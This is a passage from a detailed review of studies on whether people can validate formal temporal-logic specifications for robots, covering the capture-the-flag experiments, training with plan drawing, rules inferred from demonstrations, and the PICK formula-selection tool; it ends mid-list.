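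One likely reason is that the displays all contain the same information, which often leaves out what a person needs. In the invented case, the English version makes clear what F means but doesn't mention that blue is already in column 1 when the game begins. Neither the indentation nor the tree combines the rule with the map, so the reader has to do it. The researchers draw a narrower conclusion, that forgetting the symbols can't fully explain the poor scores, because one of the displays had no symbols.

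The researchers had also expected simpler specifications to be easier to judge. They measured complexity by the number of symbols (17 to 49) and the depth of nesting (2 to 4 levels). Neither had a significant effect, although people made slightly more errors on the more complex specifications. The range was narrow and entirely at the easy end. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News that the rules were no longer than a paragraph of text, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a rule of 500 symbols would be harder to judge than one of 50, though it very likely would be.

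### What 45 percent means

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Picking one of the three answers at random would give an expected score of 10, and always answering "valid" would give an expected score of 15, because half the cases were valid.

The average participant clearly beat the random guesser but scored slightly lower, by 1.4 answers, than someone who approves every rule. That gap is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance and doesn't show that reading the rules made people worse. But there is also no sign in the scores that reading the rules helped people do better than approving everything.

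Participants' scores don't show that they understood nothing or approved every rule. Always answering "yes" would score 50 percent only because the experimenters chose equal numbers of valid and invalid cases. It would also get every invalid case wrong, while participants got some of them right. Participants couldn't have known the mix, so they couldn't have counted on scoring 50 percent by always answering "yes".

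The 45 percent doesn't transfer to other settings because it depends on how many of the specifications are valid. Suppose people judge 60 percent of valid specifications correctly and 30 percent of invalid ones, which gives 45 percent overall when half are valid. In a workplace where nine in ten are valid, the same people would score 57 percent. Someone who always answered "yes" would score 90 percent there and still accept every invalid specification.

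If everyone had had the same 45 percent chance of being right on every case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.7 correct answers. The actual standard deviation was more than twice that, so people differed a lot in skill or in how they tended to answer. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about one person in six got 20 or more right, which someone who always answered "yes" would very rarely do. Some people could apparently do this task passably well, and it would be useful to know who they were.

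### The affirmation bias

Accuracy depended strongly on whether the specification was valid (p < 0.001). People were right more often than wrong about valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). The effect size d is the gap between the number of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call a gap above 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

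These effect sizes look larger than they would in a more familiar comparison. Every answer on these cases is either right or wrong, so each answer that switches from one to the other changes the gap between the two counts by two. Measured as the distance from an even split, the effects are about 0.4 and 0.56 standard deviations, which is consistent with the reported p-values and still substantial.

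A more serious difficulty is that two of the three possible answers meant "invalid". A person with a little skill and no bias might correctly accept 60 percent of the valid specifications and reject 60 percent of the invalid ones, but only guess at the reason for each rejection. They would then name the right reason in 30 percent of invalid cases and, if half the specifications were valid, score 45 percent overall. They would usually be right on valid cases and usually wrong on cases that allow a loss, which is the pattern that Siu and colleagues found.

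Real people probably do better than this imaginary person, because anyone who rejects a rule after finding a losing plan also knows why it is invalid. But the example shows that the accuracy figures alone don't establish a bias. A wrong answer on a case that allows a loss may also be "no plan can satisfy this", which isn't a false acceptance. People therefore accepted bad rules less often than they answered those cases wrongly.

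The third answer option may have produced part of the 2023 pattern. In the 2024 follow-up, participants had only two answers to choose from, and Siu and colleagues detected no effect of validity on accuracy. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

A real tendency to answer "valid" still seems likely. The researchers see the same tendency in Vinter's experiments on Z, and it fits older work in psychology. Peter Wason showed that people take longer to process negative information than positive, and William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people tend to keep whatever is already in place. For a person who wants to save effort, "valid" is the easier answer.

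The researchers also suggest a more specific cause. People may look for a single winning plan and stop when they find one. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of shortcut satisficing, or settling for the first option that is good enough. In the invented case, a reader would naturally picture blue going to the flag and back, check that this plan obeys the three clauses, see that it wins, and answer "valid". Each step is correct, but together they show only that some plan following the rules wins, when the question was whether every such plan does.

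People who satisfice should do fairly well when no plan can satisfy the specification, because they will look for a winning plan, fail to find one, and should notice that something is wrong. People who simply lean toward "yes" should get these cases wrong too. The researchers report large effects for the valid cases and the cases that allow a loss, but no effect in either direction for the no-plan cases. This result fits neither account neatly, and the uneven split of invalid cases makes it harder to interpret. Nobody recorded how participants reasoned, so satisficing remains a hypothesis, as the researchers present it.

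Misreading could also produce the same errors. A participant who reads "be on the flag and be at home" as "be on the flag and then be at home" supplies the missing order and will sincerely judge the rule valid. Almost none of the logic students Greenman and colleagues tested made that mistake about colored lights, but it may be much easier to make in a game where everyone knows that the flag comes before home.

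Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If people stop at the first winning plan, training could teach them to look for a losing one. If they assume an order that the rules don't specify, they may need to see a plan with its steps in the wrong order. If they simply tend to answer "yes", changing the question might work better than either.

### Familiarity with formal methods, and education

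The researchers counted 13 participants as familiar with formal methods (a self-rating of at least 4 out of 5) and 49 as unfamiliar. The self-ratings were unreliable. Some people counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, and others thought speaking several languages made them familiar with linguistics. After reading the participants' explanations, the researchers lowered some ratings but never raised any, so that the people they counted as experts would probably be experts.

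Familiarity predicted accuracy only weakly. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, so familiarity accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in people's rankings. Several familiar participants scored no better than novices. The researchers also compared how often the two groups gave each of the three answers, whether right or wrong, and found no significant difference. The "no plan" answer came closest, with p = 0.025 against a threshold of 0.017. One group had only 13 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference and is only weak evidence that experts approve rules as readily as novices do.

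The evidence about education is weaker still. It was a significant factor in the main regression (p = 0.014), but as described, that analysis treats each person's 30 answers as independent, which makes differences between people look more certain than they are. The rank correlations avoid this problem by using one score per person, and in those education was no longer significant (p = 0.079), while familiarity was (p = 0.019). The education categories were also coarse, since a master's degree in history counted the same as one in computer science.

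Experts in STL did little better than non-experts at judging rules written in it. Siu's explanation to MIT News was that even people who work in formal methods get little training in this kind of checking. They write specifications, prove things about them, or build systems that learn them. The paper suggests that experience breaking rules may help more here than experience constructing them.

### Confidence

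Even if people can't always tell whether a rule is valid, it would help if they were less confident when they were wrong. A robot could then ask for a second opinion, or a supervisor could recheck approvals given with low confidence. To test this, the researchers compared each person's average confidence on right answers with their average confidence on wrong ones.

People were slightly more confident when they were right. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny (d = 0.09). If confidence ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen average rating for right answers would be higher than one for wrong answers about 52 or 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Among the 49 unfamiliar participants, the gap was only a little larger (d = 0.123).

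The difference could be statistically significant despite being so small because the researchers compared each person with themselves, and the gap was fairly consistent across people. Someone who had watched the same colleague approve hundreds of rules might therefore learn to infer a little from an unusual hesitation, but a stranger's hesitation on a single rating carries almost no information.

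The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The researchers take this to mean that experts were equally sure of themselves either way. They may be right, but a gap as small as the one among the novices would be practically impossible to detect with 13 people, so the data do not show that experts' confidence is less informative than novices'. Experts were, however, more confident than novices while being only slightly more accurate, which is still worrying because an organization is likely to give the final say to the person who knows the notation and sounds sure.

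The researchers call their participants overconfident. That is reasonable as an informal description, but a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident" can't establish overconfidence in the strict sense. To measure that, participants would have to state the probability that each answer is right, so that someone could check whether, for example, the answers they gave an 80 percent chance were right 80 percent of the time.

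### How far the results carry

Siu and colleagues say they don't try to link their results directly to how well people would validate real robots. They list several differences between the experiment and practice, some of which made the experiment harder and others easier.

The task was new to everyone, including the experts. Participants had a tutorial and some practice questions, whereas an operator might work with the same robot for years. Participants also had to find losing plans in their heads. An engineer would usually have a simulator, and in a case as small as the invented one, a program could find a losing plan almost immediately. The 45 percent therefore measures what people can do by reading alone, which is still the right thing to measure if the claim is that people can understand a rule because it is written in logic.

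In other respects, the task was simple. The red agents stood still, so a blue plan had the same outcome every time. If they could move, participants would have to consider every possible red response to each blue plan, and a rule such as "never enter column 5, row 5" would no longer protect the blue team. The rules were short, the map was fully visible, and the goal was clear. These simplifications strengthen the negative result, because people struggled even without most of what makes real robots hard to predict.

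The mix of valid and invalid cases could make people check rules more or less carefully. Real users usually have some expectation about whether a system's rules are right. Someone who expects nearly all of them to be right will probably search less for exceptions and be more likely to accept an invalid rule, while someone who has just seen the robot do something foolish may look much harder. The researchers note that people tend to rely on examples they remember and neglect base rates, and they leave open how such expectations interact with the affirmation bias.

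The payments didn't resemble real stakes either. Participants gave up 67 cents whether they approved a losing rule or rejected a good one. In practice, approving a bad rule can lead to someone losing a job or being injured. People generally respond more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so the researchers suggest testing payments that punish mistakes. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make people reject everything, which would lower false acceptances without improving judgment.

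The small number of experts is the most important limit for the argument about auditing. Defenders of logical task models could reply that they always meant trained engineers, not the general public, to do the checking. Thirteen people who rated their own familiarity highly are too few to show how well such engineers would do with practice. But their results don't support the defenders either, and the researchers had already reviewed 25 papers with claims of interpretability and found that none included a test of the claim on people.

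### What the researchers would change

Siu and colleagues ask the formal methods community to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently understandable to people, but they don't want to abandon specifications. They propose changing what people see, how they train and, as noted above, what they have at stake. They tested none of these changes in the 2023 study.

Showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid counters the tendency to approve, because they can't simply say yes. It would also have helped with the invented case. A reader who saw the interval from 0 to 30 next to a version that requires blue to be home between steps 16 and 30 would probably ask what difference the interval makes. But if all the specifications are wrong, a person who must pick one will accept a bad rule, and may trust it more because they chose it over the others.

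Showing people examples of what the specification allows would give them something concrete to judge. If satisficing is the problem, though, the choice of examples is critical, because another winning plan would only confirm what the reader already believes. For the invented rule, the useful example is the plan in which blue stops at the flag. A computer can search for such a plan when the goal is as explicit as winning a game, but when the goal exists only in a person's head, it has no way to identify the examples that person would object to.

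One option is to rewrite the specification in an equivalent form that suits human readers. The researchers cite work by Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson on how people learn artificial grammars by grouping symbols into familiar chunks. For example, "fetch the flag and bring it home" could be one chunk instead of two clauses with two intervals. Their own experiment gives reason for caution, since the English text and the decision tree were also equivalent forms that people thought would help. A better form would have to bring out consequences of the rule that readers are likely to miss, which a friendlier presentation of the same clauses doesn't do.

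People could be trained to find the cases that break a rule. Formal methods courses give students little practice in checking whole specifications by hand, especially those with more than a few propositions. The researchers suggest learning from quality assurance, auditing and the legal professions, where people look for situations that a rule's author overlooked. A good tax lawyer, for example, asks what someone could get away with under a rule, and participants in this experiment needed to ask a similar question. It is unknown whether this habit carries over to temporal logic, and the study did not recruit anyone for having it.

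## Whether practice and feedback make people better validators

If people approve bad rules because they stop at the first winning plan they think of, making them work through each rule before they answer might help. Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested this in an experiment presented at NeurIPS in 2024. Some participants had to draw plans to support each answer, and for some of these participants a program checked the plans. On average, participants judged 65 percent of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Those who drew plans did not do significantly better than those who only read the specifications.

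The researchers call the drawing "active learning". In education, the term covers any teaching in which students do something with the material, such as solving problems or discussing it, instead of only listening. In machine learning, it describes an algorithm that chooses its own questions, as Roy and Huang's learner does when it picks traces for a teacher to label. The 2024 experiment fits the educational sense, because people had to come up with the plans themselves. This is harder than labeling plans that a computer supplies.

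### The game and the three groups

Fifty-five adults finished the experiment. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed a few people with formal methods expertise. Participants earned $15, plus $2 for each correct answer. They watched short videos, worked through a tutorial on the game and STL, and tried some practice questions. Then each judged ten specifications.

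The game was simpler than the 2023 capture-the-flag game. To win, Blue must reach a goal square within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent, and the red agents never move. Participants answered "valid" if every plan that satisfied the specification would win and "invalid" if some plan could lose, and then rated their confidence.

The control group judged the specifications by reading them. These participants had scratch paper, and the researchers point out that some may have sketched plans on it or traced them on the screen with a finger.

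Both of the other groups had to draw plans on the grid before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three plans that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they needed only one that satisfied it and lost. In the group without feedback, the software saved whatever people drew. In the group with feedback, it checked each plan and saved only those that satisfied the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, people in this group could give up and guess, but the researchers scored the guess as wrong.

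### A trial in each group

The following trial is invented, and its formula is much shorter than the ones in the study. It reuses the grid and the moves of the invented capture-the-flag case, with blue in column 1, the red agent in column 5 and the goal in column 8, all in row 5. The specification is:

F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 5) ∧ G[0,30] ¬(x = 5 ∧ y = 5)

The formula requires blue to reach the goal by step 30 and never enter the red agent's square. It doesn't mention the squares next to the red agent, where blue also loses, so the right answer is "invalid".

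Someone who believes the rule is valid might draw three plans, along rows 7, 3 and 9. All three satisfy the formula and win, so the person wrongly answers "valid". Feedback doesn't help here, because the checker correctly accepts all three plans.

Someone else overlooks the second clause and draws a plan that goes straight through the red agent. Without feedback, the software saves the plan and the person answers "invalid", which is correct but based on a mistaken plan. With feedback, the checker rejects the plan, and the person has to find a real losing plan or change their mind. One such plan runs along row 6, right past the red agent, and reaches the goal in nine steps.

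The checker can therefore correct someone who misreads a formula, but it doesn't help someone who understands the formula and hasn't thought of a losing plan. Three winning plans also prove very little. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that three plans are not an exhaustive search, and suggest that drawing plans may have narrowed people's attention to some of the possibilities.

### Results

The researchers excluded four people who talked aloud as they worked and eight they judged afterwards to have given up on the task. The table covers the remaining 43.

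| Group | People analyzed | Left out for giving up | Accuracy (mean ± SD) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 4 | 62 ± 13% | 20 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 15 | 3 | 66 ± 16% | 36 |
| Drawing, with feedback | 15 | 1 | 67 ± 16% | 40 |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The groups that drew plans took about twice as long as the control group, but their accuracy was not significantly higher (p = 0.453). The F statistic reported with that p-value, 0.0804, is probably a misprint for 0.804, which would match it. The difference is not significant with either value.

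Two choices in the analysis may have hidden part of a benefit. First, it scored guesses as wrong. People in the feedback group gave up on eight questions, so if half of their guesses were right, the group's true accuracy was one to three points higher than the table shows. Second, it excluded people who had given up, which removed nearly a quarter of the control group but only one of the 16 people who got feedback. If drawing plans helps mainly by stopping people from clicking through without thinking, this analysis would miss that benefit. But the groups were so small that the difference in exclusions could easily be chance.

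### Could the study have detected a modest benefit?

With 13 to 15 people per group and this much variation, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was at least about 16 points. The feedback group scored five points above the control group, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small loss from drawing plans to a gain of about 16 points.

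Classroom studies suggest how large an effect to expect. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of university courses and found that active learning raised exam scores by 0.47 standard deviations on average. A later analysis of one method, *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In the validation experiment, these effects would be gains of about seven and four points. Reliably detecting a seven-point gain would take about 70 people per group, and the experiment had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

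More questions per person would also help, because ten are too few to separate any real differences in skill from luck. If everyone had the same 65 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 15 points over ten questions, which is what the researchers observed.

Even if the seven-point gain is real, people would still be wrong on about three rules in ten. The researchers regard accuracy between 60 and 70 percent as unacceptable for most operational uses. The study is evidence against the hope that drawing a few plans would make validation reliable.

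The experiment also didn't really test whether practice carries over. People drew plans for the same ten rules the researchers scored them on, and nobody took a later test without the drawing. If people had been learning as they went, they should have done better on later questions, but the researchers found no significant effect of question order. The checker told people only whether a plan satisfied the formula, not whether their verdict on the rule was right. Someone could draw three plans that satisfied the formula, wrongly answer "valid" and go on to the next question without learning of the mistake.

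### Correct plans and wrong verdicts

People in the group without feedback were told to submit only plans that satisfied the specification, but 34 percent of their plans broke it. Some missed a time limit by one step, some left out whole clauses, and some were too short to be meaningful. In the group with feedback, the checker rejected 108 of 506 plans, or 21 percent.

Siu and colleagues had expected people whose plans obeyed the rules to judge those rules better. When the specification was valid, correct answers came with plans that satisfied the formula more often than wrong answers did, but when it was invalid, they did so less often. The researchers conclude that understanding the constraints doesn't translate directly into validating them.

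The logic of the task explains part of this pattern. If a specification is valid, no losing plan satisfies it, so anyone who wrongly answers "invalid" will almost always have submitted a plan that breaks the rules. The result for invalid specifications is more informative. People who wrongly approved them could usually draw winning plans that obeyed the rules. Some of those who correctly rejected them supported their answer with a plan that the specification forbids, although accuracy alone would count them as good validators.

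Wrong rejections should have been rare in the feedback group, since a person would have had to mistake a winning plan for a losing one. Most of that group's errors should then be false acceptances. A rough count supports this. The checker accepted about 2.6 plans for every question that people answered without giving up. If people saved only the minimum, roughly 80 percent of their answers were "valid", though some people may have saved extra plans while exploring. However, the researchers found no significant effect of validity on accuracy across the whole experiment. They don't report accuracy on valid and invalid cases separately for each group, so it is unclear whether feedback reduced false acceptances.

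At least one participant described a good strategy in their comments. This participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then asked whether it might still run out of time if it couldn't get caught. In the invented trial, this strategy leads directly to the plan along row 6. Six participants described the two ways to lose as separate things to check. The researchers didn't teach the strategy, but they again suggest training people to use it.

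### Confidence, effort and expertise

The researchers also hoped that drawing plans would make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group was significantly more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. The group that drew plans without feedback came closest, but its result (p = 0.040) missed the significance threshold of 0.016. The researchers call this result promising, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

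People with more experience in science and engineering tended to be more confident, especially when they were wrong (the correlation was 0.53 for wrong answers and 0.32 for right ones). The researchers write that better performance justifies this confidence, but their main analysis found no significant link between a science background and accuracy. In the control group alone, the correlation between science experience and score was 0.599 (p = 0.030), which also missed the study's threshold for significance. This correlation looked weaker in the groups that drew plans, so drawing may help people with less background, but the control group had too few such people to test this.

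The study provides little evidence about experts because only seven participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5, fewer than the 13 in 2023. Familiarity had no significant effect on scores.

Feedback did seem to make the work more bearable. Fourteen people described the task as confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had drawn plans without feedback, and only one was in the feedback group, although that group worked the longest. This would matter to an organization that wants its staff to check rules all day, even if the checker didn't make them more accurate.

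### Why 65 percent is not an improvement on 45

The rise from 45 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2024 is not good evidence that active learning helps, because the control group, which drew nothing, scored 62 percent. The two experiments also differed in several ways that affect the score.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What blue must do | Fetch a flag and bring it home | Reach a square within 30 steps |
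| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Rules per person | 30 | 10 |
| Share of valid rules | Half | Not reported |
| Rules that no plan can satisfy | Some | None |
| Symbols per formula | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Levels of nesting | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| People left out for giving up | None | 8 |

The number of possible answers probably matters most. The imaginary person who judges 60 percent of rules correctly but guesses at the reasons would score 45 percent with three possible answers and 60 percent with two. The simpler goal and the removal of people who gave up should also have raised the 2024 score, while the longer formulas should have lowered it.

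The 65 percent is harder to interpret, even by itself, because the share of valid rules is unreported. If six or seven of the ten rules were valid, approving every rule would score 60 or 70 percent.

### What else might train a validator

There is very little other evidence on training people for this task. The 1990s experiments on Z that Siu and colleagues reviewed in 2023 suggest that long experience helps more than short courses, consistent with the researchers' own doubt that a single session is long enough. Most of the strong results on active learning come from courses that last a semester or more. The LTL Tutor by Prasad and colleagues drills people in what formulas mean, but nobody has tested whether this makes them better at judging whether a rule fits a goal. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained people to validate temporal logic rules over several sessions and then tested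 them on new ones.

The researchers also suggest having a computer find the awkward plans and show them to people, using STL's robustness score to pick plans that only just satisfy the specification. This would work well in the invented trial, because the plans that satisfy the clause about the red agent by the smallest margin pass right next to it and lose. It would work less well if the clause were missing, because there would be no margin to measure, and a plan that ran straight into the red agent would look no more suspicious than any other route to the goal.

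## When people's stated rules differ from the rules they follow

People who teach a robot their own task have to supply the goal themselves, unlike the participants in the capture-the-flag experiments, and they may not be able to state all of it. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, had 35 people arrange colored objects in a box and inferred rules from the arrangements. The inferred rules were far more complete than the rules the same people stated.

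This study uses spatial logic. Its formulas describe a finished arrangement and have no temporal operators like "always" or "until", so the study can't show whether people understand LTL or STL. The study is relevant here because the rules came from people's own demonstrations, and the researchers could ask those people what they meant.

### How the system infers rules

The logic treats objects as rectangles on a table and has two basic relations, "lies to one side of" and "touches", each of which can take a compass direction. The relations apply to whole colors. "Blue is north of red" requires every blue object to be north of every red one, while "blue touches blue" only requires each blue object to touch at least one other blue object.

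The system first searches for formulas that are true of every demonstration. Each formula is a single relation or several relations joined by "or". Some of these formulas will be true by coincidence, so the system scatters the objects at random 100 times and measures the fraction of objects that satisfy each formula. It raises that fraction to the power of the number of relevant objects in the demonstrations to estimate the probability that the demonstrations satisfied the formula by luck. If the estimate is below 0.05, the system keeps the formula. The inferred specification requires all the formulas that the system keeps.

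Suppose someone gives two demonstrations with two blue objects in each. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate rule | True of both demonstrations? | Random blue objects that satisfy it | Probability of luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is west of green | No | | | Dropped |
| Blue is north of red | Yes | 40% | 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026 | Kept |
| Blue is inside the box | Yes | 60% | 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 | Dropped |
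| Blue touches blue | Yes | 2% | 0.02⁴ ≈ 0.0000002 | Kept |

If the person gives a third demonstration, again with two blue objects inside the box, the probability for the box rule falls to 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047 and the system keeps the rule. The person may have wanted the objects in the box all along. The result also depends on the cutoff. *Inference and Task Planning over Spatially Complex Problems* (Cuellar, 2022) works through a similar example with a cutoff of 0.01, which eliminates "blue is north of red" at the same probability of 0.026.

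With more demonstrations, the 0.05 cutoff removes very little. Participants in the study gave eight demonstrations with two to four objects of each color, or about 24 objects per color. With that many objects, a formula passes even if 88 percent of randomly placed objects satisfy it. Almost any regularity will therefore pass, including a habit that the person doesn't care about. The calculation also assumes that objects satisfy a formula independently of one another, which Cuellar and colleagues concede may not be realistic. This assumption is clearly false for touching, since if one blue object touches another, the second also touches the first.

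### What the participants did

Participants first made five arrangements without any instructions. They then saw eight examples, which the researchers had generated from 12 rules in the spatial logic, and made eight arrangements of their own that followed whatever patterns they noticed. Next, they described the patterns in English. The researchers introduced the logic only after that, and asked participants to write their rules in it.

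A program then produced two new arrangements, one from the inferred rules and one from the rules the participant had entered. Participants saw them side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each matched the patterns in their own demonstrations. They were also asked which matched better, but the researchers don't report the answers.

For 20 of the 35 participants, the system estimated luck from random placements, as described above. For the other 15, it used the arrangements the first group had made without instructions. The second method is a useful check because people don't scatter objects at random even when nobody gives them a rule. The two groups rated the arrangements from the inferred rules similarly (p = 0.87), although with so few people a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

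### Inferred, described and entered rules

The 12 rules fall into four types of three rules each. The table shows the average percentage of participants for whom each source contained the rules.

| Type of rule | Inferred from demonstrations | Described in English | Entered in the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One color lies north or east of another | 100 | 94 | 83 |
| Objects touch another of their own color | 100 | 83 | 20 |
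| Objects fit into a corner formed by walls or other objects | 90 | 63 | 7 |
| Objects are inside the box | 80 | 3 | 2 |
| All 12 rules | 92 | 61 | 28 |

The inferred rules also did better than the entered ones on each of the 12 rules. The reported p-value for this comparison, 0.00048, is about the smallest the test can produce with 12 pairs. But the test treats the rules as the sample, and they come in near-identical sets of three, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value.

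Participants' ratings support the same conclusion. They generally agreed that the arrangement from the inferred rules matched their demonstrations and disagreed that the one from their own rules did. Both results were highly significant. The researchers conclude that people had misstated their intent. The ratings also show that people could recognize the problem once they saw an arrangement that their rules allowed.

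However, the ratings reveal rules that are too loose better than rules that are too strict. If someone's rules don't mention the box, the program may put objects anywhere on the table, and the result looks wrong. But an inferred specification with ten unnecessary rules could still produce a good arrangement. The researchers report how often the 12 target rules appeared but not how many other rules the system inferred, even though it checked about 49,000 formulas per person.

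### Why people left rules out

Some of the gap is due to notation. Participants had only just learned the logic, and the corner rules are long formulas that few people would write unaided. English descriptions contained more than twice as many of the rules. A better interface might also have helped. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a query interface to express behaviors in LTL over finite traces, although some had trouble with parts of the syntax.

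Only 3 percent of the English descriptions said that objects go inside the box. Notation doesn't explain this omission, and participants most likely thought the rule was too obvious to mention. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), which tests whether AI models can infer household preferences from a few demonstrations, starts from the observation that speakers leave out what their listeners can fill in. A colleague asked to pack a box would put things in it without being told, but a program that follows only the stated rules might not.

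People also use the same English word for different rules. Several participants wrote that objects were "clustering" around a corner, but some always placed the objects against the walls, while others only placed them nearby. A system that translated "clustering" into a single formula would get the rule wrong for one group or the other.

Scoring also involves judgment. In a pilot with five people, Cuellar counted "blue pieces go roughly in the top left corner" and "red pieces go in the bottom left" as stating the rule that blue is north of red. He didn't count a preference for two-by-two grids as stating a corner rule, although following that preference would usually satisfy the rule. All five participants left out at least one rule that their demonstrations had followed. On average they stated 71 percent of the inferred rules, close to what the 2025 figures for English suggest.

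### Whose rules were they?

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers built the target rules into the examples participants saw first. Participants were trying to continue someone else's pattern, so the high score for the inferred rules partly shows that they copied it well. Someone could reproduce "each red object touches another red object" without having that rule in mind, and in that case leaving it out of a description wouldn't be a failure to state their intent. A packer who has developed their own habits over several years might be able to state them better, or might have stopped noticing them.

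The researchers generated the examples from rules in their logic, so the system could express everything it needed to find. In the pilot, however, two participants had preferences that were not among the rules the system inferred. One gave the generated arrangement 2 out of 5, partly because the objects' edges didn't line up, and the other took a point off because the red and blue objects formed L-shapes. Cuellar thinks that using a few identical objects per color encouraged people to look for shapes, and one participant was reminded of Tetris.

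### What a match or mismatch proves

Even with these limits, the study raises a problem for anyone who validates a rule by comparing it with what they said they wanted. Suppose you always have the lab cleaned before the robot goes in, but you describe the task as "clean the lab and have the robot visit it". A system returns the loose rule, F clean ∧ F lab. You read it correctly and approve it because it matches your description, which also leaves out the order.

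Suppose the system infers (¬lab U clean) ∧ F lab from your demonstrations. You might object that you never asked for an order and delete the ordering clause, which you needed. In the box study, comparing the inferred rules with people's written descriptions would have cast doubt on each inside-the-box rule for at least about 70% of people, even though their arrangements had followed it.

People can leave out a rule without rejecting it. Most would probably agree with "blue objects go inside the box" if they saw it, since recognizing a rule is easier than thinking of it. The study can't confirm this, because participants saw arrangements made from the inferred rules but never judged the rules themselves. Roy and Huang's learner can ask the user whether a requirement is missing, which may prompt people to mention an obvious rule, but only if they notice that the learner lacks it.

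People also give instructions that are stricter than what they want. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) describe a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the patient is in the hallway, a robot that follows the instructions literally still goes to the room first. A nurse who says "and then" between two deliveries may not care about their order. If so, a formula that leaves out the order would be right even though it conflicts with the instruction.

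Demonstrations also have gaps, so they can't settle every conflict. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. Because they can't attend to everything at once, they may reliably avoid the hot stove but fail to keep the knife away from every person. An inference method that keeps only the rules every demonstration follows would then drop "stay away from people". When the demonstrations and the person's description disagree, someone has to ask the person about that point.

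### The nearest temporal study

No published study seems to have shown people temporal formulas inferred from their own demonstrations and asked whether the formulas matched what they meant. Researchers usually score the inferred formula against one they chose in advance, as in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* used a simulated user to answer the system's questions.

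The closest evidence comes from the user study in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, where 27 people taught a robot to set a dinner table. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three attempts that the robot chose because it was unsure whether they were acceptable. The robot then set the table three more times. The researchers assigned the task, so they knew the correct LTL formula.

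None of the 81 final attempts produced a wrong table setting, but the correct formula was ranked most probable for only 16 of the 27 people. For another six, the top-ranked formula differed from the correct one by one clause, and for the remaining five it differed by more. The robot can succeed anyway because it plans against all the formulas it rates as likely, and an unnecessary restriction usually doesn't spoil the result. Nobody reports showing people the formulas. Anyone who approved the robot's behavior would have been right about what they saw, but their approval would have been weak evidence that the top-ranked formula was correct.

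### Intent can change during the check

Validation also assumes that what the person wants stays the same while they check. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this assumption fail in a different setting. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool for evaluating language model outputs. Grading the outputs changed the practitioners' criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift, and some went back and revised earlier grades. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

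A study of nine people grading text is weak evidence about how people judge robot rules, but the same mechanism is plausible there. Someone might approve "stay out of the laboratory until it is clean", watch the robot wait in the corridor for an hour, and decide that it should have done something else. The rule may have been what they wanted when they approved it, so calling the approval a false acceptance would assume a fixed intent that they didn't yet have. The capture-the-flag scores don't reflect this problem because winning meant the same thing throughout the experiment. Changes in intent could also explain some of the inconsistent answers people give when they classify example behaviors.

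*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar shift in people's criteria after they looked at outputs, and raises the question of how much of it was a real change and how much was a reaction to those specific outputs. If people were even partly reacting to the outputs, the examples a system shows could influence which rule a person ends up wanting.

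## Choosing between rival formulas by classifying example behaviors

People who forget to state a rule may still notice when a behavior breaks it. Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) that relies on this ability. The person accepts or rejects example behaviors on which several candidate formulas disagree, and the tool uses those answers to choose between the formulas, so the person doesn't have to read any of them. In a test on LTL, people with almost no knowledge of the logic got the right formula 56 percent of the time.

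### From a description to one formula

PICK usually starts with about four candidate formulas. They can come from different language models, several runs of one model, or deliberate changes to a formula that a model wrote. The program groups logically equivalent candidates, since no trace can distinguish them, but keeps each version so the user can choose the clearest one at the end.

It then searches for distinguishing traces and displays them in pairs, because research on learning suggests that people notice small differences better when they see examples side by side. The person marks each trace as accept, reject or unsure, and the answer affects every candidate:

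- If the person accepts a trace, each candidate that allows it gets an upvote and each candidate that forbids it gets a downvote.
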